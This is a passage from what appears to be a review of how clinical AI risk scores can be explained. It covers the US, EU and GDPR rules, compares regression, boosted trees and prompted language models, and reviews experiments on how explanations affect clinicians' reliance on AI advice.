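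Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of them, including the intended use, the target patients, the known risks, the training data and the external validation. Developers also had to follow certain risk management practices. These requirements provide transparency about the system, but they don't explain an individual patient's risk.

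ONC has withdrawn both requirements, effective December 28, 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but ONC kept its plan to drop the source attributes.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for the withdrawal. Clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments were against the withdrawal. Some commenters argued that the main readers of the cards were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools.

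Those commenters have the better argument, because the committee that approved the tool can use a description of the training data, even though a doctor treating the woman at night cannot. From the end of December, a hospital will get these details only if it asks for them, ideally in the purchase contract. A hospital that fits its own logistic regression loses less, because it already knows which records it used, whereas only the vendor of a language model knows what data went into it. The requirement also never covered a doctor who pasted a patient's record into a separate chatbot, since it applied only to tools supplied with certified software.

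### The EU's AI Act and its later deadlines

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that users, such as hospitals, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions,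 assign competent staff and monitor the system.

These articles do not make clear how much explanation a doctor needs to "interpret" a risk of 20%. On one reading, the doctor needs to know only what the number means and how well the system is calibrated. A stricter reading would also require the reasons for this patient's number. The words "where applicable" favor the less strict reading, because they suggest that some high-risk systems will have no explanatory features to describe.

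Article 86 gives patients significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the hospital for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom a triage system sent to the back of the queue could use it, but the woman in intensive care probably could not if her risk estimate came from software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

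The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Systems already on the market are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right in Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

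The duties on medical software may also be reduced before they take effect. The amended Act lets the Commission limit requirements that overlap with equally protective device rules, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly.

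Prompting makes it harder to determine who has to comply. A hospital that gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose can become the provider of the resulting system, and would then have to write the instructions and document the accuracy itself. Some software that hospitals build for their own use is exempt from outside assessment under device law, so the status of a prompt the hospital writes itself is less clear. Since August 2025, the company behind the model has had a separate duty to inform businesses that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Many open-source models are exempt from this duty.

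### What the EU's top court counts as an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

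According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It could be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The court's interpretation binds national courts throughout the EU.

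The blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law (2025) notes that providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the standard. Patients therefore need an explanation even when the model is readable. Sending the woman the logistic regression equation behind her 20% might satisfy a statistician but would tell most patients very little.

But the hospital can easily turn the equation into the kind of explanation the court describes. Her risk would have been 12% if her lactate had been 2 mmol/L instead of 4, and also 12% if she had not been on a ventilator. With both changes it would have been 7%, below the team's 10% threshold for an early conversation.

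A hospital can make the same comparisons with a prompted model by changing the lactate value in the prompt and running the model again. The result shows how the model behaves, even if the model's written explanation is wrong. Answering such a request with the written explanation alone would be risky, because it may sound plausible but omit the real cause, and then it would not describe the principles actually applied.

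It is unclear whether any of this applies to clinical risk scores, since a doctor normally makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that routinely refused intensive care on the basis of a score. But both cases were about credit, and neither settles how the reasoning applies to treatment.

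### Reporting standards for researchers

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins, Moons and colleagues, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. To follow it, researchers should describe their data, their handling of missing values and the model's performance. They should also provide the model as a formula, code, file or API, so that others can use it to make predictions, and state any restrictions on access.

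TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, adapts the checklist to language models. It adds items on details that classical models don't have, such as the exact version, the prompts and settings like temperature. The brain hemorrhage study ran GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website, so it could not have met the item on versions.

Journals can ask authors to follow these guidelines, but the guidelines have no legal force over hospitals or vendors. They cover only how a study is reported, so a study of a completely opaque model can comply in full by describing the model accurately.

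| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an explanation of one output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Software makers | In force | Only if the software is to stay outside device regulation |
| US certification rules on predictive tools | Developers of certified record software | End on December 28, 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers, and hospitals that use the systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | On request, for the uses in Annex III |
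| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Organizations responsible for automated decisions | In force | On request |
| TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM | Nobody by law | Published in 2024 and 2025 | No |

### Four systems against the requirements

The hospital could estimate the woman's risk with any of four systems: a logistic regression with about ten inputs, boosted trees with SHAP, a closed language model prompted through an API, or an open-weight language model on its own server. The table compares them on the requirements that recur in these rules.

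| Requirement | Logistic regression | Boosted trees with SHAP | Prompted closed model | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the training data | Yes | Yes | In outline | In outline |
| Report results on similar patients | After local testing | After local testing | After local testing | After local testing |
| Keep the tested version in use | Yes | Yes | Until the vendor retires it | Yes |
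| Let others run the same model | Yes | Yes | Only through the vendor | Yes |
| Give the main factors behind one patient's risk | Yes | Mostly | No | Not reliably |
| Show how different data would change the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes, with repeated runs |

Any developer can state a system's purpose and inputs. With a language model, the inputs are the text of the prompt, which the hospital can store for every patient. The FDA recommends presenting the most decision-relevant information first so that clinicians aren't overloaded. A stored prompt of 6,000 tokens is complete but not very helpful, while a classical model with ten named inputs meets the recommendation with no extra work.

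Classical models and language models differ more sharply in how much is known about their training data. The hospital knows which patients its regression and tree models were trained on. Vendors of closed models rarely publish their training data, and most open-weight releases leave out the training text. EU law requires a public summary, but a summary of web pages and books can't show whether a model suits elderly patients with sepsis. The FDA wants the data described so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients. They can't clearly judge this for a model trained on general text, so they have to rely on the model's results on local patients instead.

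All four systems can have such results, because testing requires only past patients with known outcomes and a way to run the model. The hospital has to test the exact prompt it will use, and scores on medical exams can't replace that test.

The local open-weight model meets the next two requirements much better than the closed one. The hospital can keep the model file as long as it likes and give other researchers the same file and prompt. With a closed model, both depend on the vendor. TRIPOD+AI accepts access through an API as long as researchers report the restrictions, so a study of a closed model can comply even though nobody can repeat it once the vendor withdraws that version.

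Hosting the language model locally helps much less with explaining one patient's risk. In a regression, the terms themselves explain the prediction. Tree models are rated "mostly" because SHAP values hide interactions between variables. With a closed language model, the only explanation available is the one it generates, which may not reflect how it produced the prediction. With an open-weight model, a researcher could also examine the activations, but these give only a partial account.

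The last requirement takes only arithmetic for the regression and one more run for the trees. A language model needs several runs per version of the record, and if the record includes clinical notes, someone has to find and change every mention of the altered value. If the hospital changes the lactate field to 2 but a nurse's note still mentions a lactate of 4, the model receives contradictory information, and its answer no longer shows the effect of a lower lactate.

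### Tested accuracy in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for explanations is often mistaken. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors can't explain why many effective treatments work. They had good evidence that aspirin and lithium worked, but they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible theories of disease have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should demand careful tests of a model on a well-defined task, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is explainable can harm patients.

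The argument suits risk scores in one respect. Nobody can check the woman's 20% risk of death against her own outcome, because both death and survival are compatible with it. Recalculating the regression by hand doesn't help a doctor much either, because it checks the software's arithmetic but not whether the equation's weights are right.

Only a calibration check on groups of patients can show whether a predicted risk is right. If 400 past patients each had a predicted 20% risk of death and the predictions were right, the number of deaths would usually be between 64 and 96. A count outside that range suggests the predictions are wrong, however sensible the explanations look. This check works equally well for an equation and a closed language model.

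Records of many decisions by a system in use can also expose problems that explanations of single decisions would not. Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but clinicians' review raised the approval rate to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals.

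But the comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas AUROC and calibration measure only how well a model predicts. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk could have passed further accuracy tests and still been dangerous to use for admissions. An equivalent trial of a model would compare patients whose doctors received its score with patients whose doctors did not. None of the comparisons between prompted and classical models described so far did this.

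Drug trials also work because every tablet contains the same substance. But a vendor can replace a closed model, and hospital staff can edit a prompt in a minute. Such an edit may greatly change the number of false alarms. London's standard therefore requires the hospital to treat the model version, prompt and threshold as one product and to retest it after any change.

London's argument is also difficult to use in defense of prompting, because it justifies opacity by greater accuracy, and prompted models have usually been less accurate than classical ones on structured data. The argument better defends boosted trees against Rudin, who would prefer a readable model. It supports prompting most strongly where a hospital has notes but few labelled records, but such a hospital will struggle to collect enough outcomes for the tests London requires.

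### Checking a recommendation without explaining the model

Doctors can sometimes check a language model's recommendation without knowing how the model works. Suppose it recommends measuring the woman's lactate again, quotes her result of 4.0 mmol/L and cites a sepsis guideline that calls for a second measurement when the first is above 2 mmol/L. The doctor can look up the result and the guideline. If both are right, the advice is sound, and it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model produced the advice, because the doctor is relying on the guideline and the laboratory.

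The FDA accepts this kind of review. In one of its examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure, identifies the practice guidelines behind them, shows how the patient's data match the criteria and points out missing information. A language model that did this reliably could support independent review better than boosted trees with a SHAP chart, which shows a doctor what influenced a prediction but cites no medical source for it.

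Checking that quotations are accurate does not reveal what they leave out, such as an allergy recorded on another page, so the doctor has to know the record or search it. Language models also invent facts. In the emergency department study, about a quarter of Gemini's summaries contained a clinical fact that a program could not find in the source, so the doctor would have to check the quotations every time.

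A risk score is much harder to check in this way. The model might support its 20% estimate by quoting the woman's age, lactate and ventilation. The doctor can confirm all three and agree that each raises the risk, but the same facts would support 10% or 40% equally well, and no guideline gives the risk for this exact combination. The team's decision depends on where the risk falls relative to the 10% threshold, and the quotations can't establish that.

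If the score changes the doctor's mind, the doctor is relying on the part that the quotations don't support. Defenders of prompting could reply that the doctor should review the decision and ignore the exact number. The doctor can see from the quoted facts that an elderly patient with sepsis on a ventilator may well need an early conversation about her goals, but if those facts are enough, the score was unnecessary.

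Premise 4 is partly wrong, because test results can give a doctor good grounds for using a score that nobody can recompute. The screen could show that, of the last 400 patients with a predicted risk of about 20%, 83 died in the hospital. The doctor can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and it directly supports the predicted risk. The FDA also recommends showing clinicians validation results.

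The doctor can't learn from the test results whether this patient differs from the other 400. Suppose she also has advanced cancer, mentioned once in a long note. The doctor can see that the regression equation leaves cancer out, but can't see whether the prompted model took it into account, even though the note was in the prompt. Raising the prompted model's estimate might count the cancer twice, and leaving the estimate unchanged might ignore it. Doctors who combine a score with their own knowledge need to know what the score already includes. This need is narrower than the one in premise 4, but prompting alone does not meet it.

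A hospital could partly meet it with extra software that removes every mention of the cancer, runs the prompt again several times and displays the predicted risks with and without those mentions. A large difference would show the doctor that the cancer had affected the prediction. This would work only for factors someone had thought to test, and the hospital would have to check that the software found every mention in the notes.

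## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

An explanation, such as showing a doctor a patient's risk with and without her cancer, is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In decision support, explanations need to help clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In experiments, written explanations have sometimes helped clinicians accept correct advice, but there is little evidence that any kind of explanation helps them reject incorrect advice.

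| | Clinician accepts it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a model gives right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 56 of the 80 right recommendations and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. If a decision is correct exactly when the doctor accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, the doctors decide correctly for 56 + 14 = 70 patients. Now suppose explanations lead them to accept 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. Accuracy improves, with correct decisions for 72 + 2 = 74 patients, but the doctors now accept 18 wrong recommendations instead of 6. An experiment therefore has to report results separately for cases with wrong advice.

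### Heat maps and feature charts

In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw an explanation that marked the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For some cases, the researchers deliberately used a systematically biased model.

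Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is possible, but the experiment did not establish one. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

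Later evidence on heat maps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

If the problem is mainly with images, as Cinà and colleagues argue, charts of named features should work better. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple account of which features mattered most. The AI recommendation strongly influenced the doses,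 but adding the feature importances did not increase its influence. This result does not show whether the explanations made doctors more selective, because doctors could follow better advice more and worse advice less without changing the average influence.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations instead of charts in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each group diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

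Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (p = 0.040). At first sight, this is the best evidence that written explanations help doctors. But the prompts also changed the quality of the advice:

| GPT-4's output | Its diagnosis was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
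|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses (first one counted) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong. Agreement means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, so it includes cases where the radiologist would have reached that diagnosis anyway.

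GPT-4 was right about one more of the 20 patients with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer. Better advice on that one patient could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. After statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, the results still favored step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and they found no significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which AI support made a larger difference.

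Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a language model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often after reading the reasoning as after reading the short answer. The reasoning had an advantage over the short answer because the advice was better and radiologists agreed with correct advice more often.

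### Fluent text as the more usable explanation

Written explanations can identify a clinical sign, show why it matters and connect it to the conclusion in the language doctors use with each other. Defenders can argue that this makes them useful to doctors who can't interpret a heat map or SHAP chart, while critics can object that it also makes wrong answers convincing.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared text with other displays in two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was always right about 10 of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The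 table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output:

| Display | AI was right | AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. People who read them were still more accurate overall because the AI was right about five photographs in six. At the rates in the table, text gives higher overall accuracy than the prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose text, even though it made people defer more to the AI.

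GPT-4V explained predictions made by a different model. When that model mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the usual criteria for melanoma, for example by noting that its two halves did not match. The clinical signs in such explanations were rarely invented, but many were ambiguous or only partly present. Because these explanations are written to support a given answer, they do little to warn clinicians when that answer is wrong.

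Xu and colleagues attribute the extra deference to a story being easier to follow than a heat map or a comparison of images. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, text had its clearest advantage over heat maps and image comparisons among the explanations rated low in quality. This supports the objection that people find fluent explanations persuasive regardless of their quality.

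This study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, though, because the four displays also contained different information, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the worry about fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give people the same facts and advice in both polished and plain wording.

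Early medical training may not offer much protection against misleading AI explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

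### How much expertise protects doctors

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians named the three most likely diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. With AI, the share whose first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with only a prediction and 17.7 points with a text explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

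Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be over-relying on the AI, but would be no less accurate. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

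The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts participants as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw two or three such cases on average. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 70% to 80% chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential.

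The physicians' confidence, however, matched their accuracy better with text than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can order another test or ask a colleague, so this benefit could matter even if text doesn't improve the diagnosis itself.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less resilient. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience protected them only partly.

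When clinicians see the AI's output may matter as much as how it is explained. In both experiments by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the output before or after making their own diagnosis. However, the share of physicians who met the study's definition of deferential rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the output with text first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. A hospital may have to choose between fewer missed diagnoses and more independent judgments.

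### What clinicians say they want

Explanations look better in interviews and surveys than in these experiments. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study with cardiovascular staff, most participants liked SHAP charts, especially the colored bars, which they could read quickly. They also asked for normal ranges beside the patient's values. One clinician did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels unclear until the researchers explained them.

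Different groups of clinicians preferred different explanation formats. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, intensive care clinicians rated a SHAP heat map that showed changes over time as the most useful display for predicting intubation. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or an example of how different data would change the advice. One interviewee said that the tree left room for their own decision making.

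These preferences are useful for designing a screen, but they don't show that the preferred display improves decisions. One of the cardiovascular clinicians liked the SHAP chart because the blood test at the top was the one the clinician would have guessed. A chart can match a doctor's expectations even when the prediction is wrong, and then it only makes the doctor more confident in the wrong prediction. In the prescribing experiment, how useful doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their doses.

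Some surveys treat greater trust as a success in itself. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with language-model text increased their trust in the prediction. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, part of a project on hospital admission for COVID-19, researchers asked 10 clinicians for their opinions of SHAP, a tree-based explanation and a Bayesian network, a readable model of how probabilities depend on each other. In a student thesis from the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones. This is substantial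 over-reliance, but the thesis abstract reports no comparison with unexplained predictions, so the explanations may not have caused it.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, surveyed 240 doctors and nurses and 480 patients or caregivers at five Chinese hospitals about whether they would use language models at all. Of the doctors and nurses, 116 were willing. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of willingness by 3.8, and each point of clarity about legal responsibility multiplied them by 1.6. Privacy concerns lowered the odds.

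Yang and colleagues conclude that trust is "rooted in transparency", but the measures they report for clinicians cover trust, usefulness, privacy, legal responsibility and experience with digital tools, not transparency or explanations of a prediction. In the interviews, clinicians talked about misinformation, accountability, training and how a language model would fit into their work. The survey therefore can't show whether clinicians would be more willing to use a language model if it came with explanations of its predictions. The link between trusting a tool and being willing to use it is also unsurprising, and the survey measured only whether clinicians intended to use a language model, not whether they did.

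### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases or images with a known answer. Vignettes let researchers control when the advice is wrong, which would be unethical with real patients. But they also leave out much of what affects how much doctors rely on advice. Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists at least 10 seconds per case and no upper limit. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw a photograph with no medical history and could not examine the patient.

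Time pressure could change the results in either direction. A hurried doctor might accept a fluent explanation without checking it, or might skip the text and look only at the number. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' study averaged 189 words. Reading one for each patient in a 20-bed unit would take about 16 minutes at 240 words a minute, not including time to check anything against the record.

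Wrong advice was also common in the vignettes, making up 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions and 20% to 35% of GPT-4's diagnoses for the radiologists. Clinicians may stay alert when they keep seeing obvious mistakes, but could become less careful with a system that is right for weeks.

Studies closer to ordinary practice are beginning to appear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomized study, tested AI suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and reports a sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, examined whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without the chatbot. This suggests that doctors weren't copying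 wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they caught particular errors.

Whether a model diagnoses or predicts risk may matter even more than time pressure. A radiologist can look at the scan again and reject a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor cannot check a predicted 20% risk of death in the same way. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify. Over-reliance on risk scores could therefore be worse than these experiments on diagnosis suggest. Researchers could test this by giving doctors both calibrated and deliberately inflated risks, with and without explanations, and counting the needless decisions that result from the inflated ones.

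## Systems that combine language models with classical models

A hospital can use both kinds of model together, with a language model processing the text and a classical model computing the risk. Researchers have divided the work between them in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the calculation people can inspect and how often the language model has to run.

### Extracting named features from notes

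In one design, a language model answers fixed questions about a patient's notes, such as whether the patient has advanced cancer, and the answers become the inputs to an interpretable classifier. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck model because the notes can affect the prediction only through the concepts in those questions. In the emergency department study's two-stage pipeline, by contrast, the language model both summarized the notes and estimated the risk.

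Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, tested the design on discharge summaries from 7,450 hospital admissions. The task was to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, other dementias and no dementia. GPT-4 first turned the dementia chapter of a medical textbook into a list of clinical features, which the researchers edited down to 254. GPT-4 then answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for every feature in every summary. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the diagnosis from these answers.

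The regression got 72% of the held-out cases right. A logistic regression on words and short phrases got 64%, and GPT-4 got 48% when the researchers asked it for the diagnosis directly. About 47% of the admissions had no dementia, so GPT-4 alone was barely more accurate than answering "no dementia" every time. GPT-4 was far more useful for answering small questions than for making the diagnosis itself. But the task was to label a condition from notes written at the end of a stay, which is easier than predicting an event.

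The regression has about 3,000 weights (254 features × three possible answers × four diagnoses), too many to read in practice, but the strongest are still informative. One of its top signs of vascular dementia was the absence of a narrowed blood vessel, which makes little sense for a disease of the blood vessels. A doctor who saw that weight would have reason to check the data and the extraction for errors.

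The main objection to this design is that anyone can follow the regression, but its inputs come from a model that nobody can inspect. Kashyap and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by hand for ten features, using 20 notes for each. GPT-4 was right 86% of the time overall but only 50% of the time for forgetfulness. It marked one patient as forgetful because she did not know her home medications. If the 86% accuracy holds for all 254 features, each patient has about 36 wrong answers on average. With only ten features, all ten would be right for 22% of patients, assuming that the errors are independent.

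A wrong answer about a note is much easier to catch than a wrong risk estimate, so the objection is only partly right. Anyone with access to the notes can check whether they mention cancer, but nobody can look up whether a patient's risk is really 20%. GPT-4 also had to supply the sentences supporting each "yes" or "uncertain", which makes false positives quick to check. Omissions take longer because someone has to search the whole note.

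A feature that does not measure what its name suggests is harder to catch. Suppose the language model tends to mark patients as frail when a nurse has written that the family expects the worst. The weight for frailty would partly reflect the family's expectations, and the predictions might become more accurate, but the equation would still label the feature "frailty". To find such problems, staff would need to label a sample of notes for each feature and study where their labels differ from the model's. At 200 notes per feature, five features would require 1,000 checks and 254 features would require more than 50,000. Short feature lists are therefore better for the extraction step as well as for the equation.

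Developers may also give up some readability to gain accuracy. *ShifaMind* (2026), which applies a concept bottleneck to diagnosis coding, notes that some recent versions of this design replace each concept's single score with an embedding. A reader can then see the concept's name but not what the model recorded about it.

### The 70-year-old woman's notes

The regression estimated a 20% risk of death for the woman with sepsis from her age, lactate and ventilation. Suppose the hospital adds five yes-or-no features from the notes, including advanced cancer, which has a weight of 0.9. For simplicity, the existing weights and the starting value stay the same, and she has none of the other four features.

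If the language model finds the one mention of cancer in her long notes, her log-odds rise from −1.4 to −0.5, which raises her risk from 20% to 38%. Missing the mention would not change the decision at the team's 10% threshold, but it would at a threshold of 33%.

The screen can show "advanced cancer: no" beside the 20%. A doctor who knows about the cancer can change the answer to "yes" and get 38%, without the risk of counting the cancer twice that came with prompting alone. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examines the same kind of correction in a model for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

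The number of language-model calls depends on how the hospital prompts the model. For 1,000 patients, using one prompt to cover all five features takes 1,000 calls, while using a separate prompt for each feature and running it three times for a majority vote takes 15,000. With 6,000 tokens of notes per call and a short answer, the 15,000 calls cost about $31 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Long feature lists cost far more. Kashyap and colleagues' method makes 254,000 calls per 1,000 patients. They estimated that their whole dataset would cost $240,540 at GPT-4's June 2024 prices, or about $32 per patient. The same number of tokens would cost about $2,500 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 34 cents per patient. Their shortcut uses embeddings to select the 3% of note and feature pairs most likely to match, and assumes that the feature is absent from the rest. This cut the estimate to $7,216, but the 72% accuracy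 came from the full extraction.

### Using a language model once, to build the model

A language model can also help developers design a classical model without being used in its predictions. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari et al., 2026) describes HACHI, a system that automates most of this design work. An AI agent looks for phrases in past notes that are associated with the outcome and turns them into yes-or-no questions. It answers each question for every past patient, fits a linear model and keeps the questions that improve it. Clinicians and data scientists then review the model and change the instructions for the next round.

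One of their tests was to predict which children with a head injury would turn out to have a brain injury, so that fewer would need a CT scan. The team wanted a model with five questions and reached it in four rounds:

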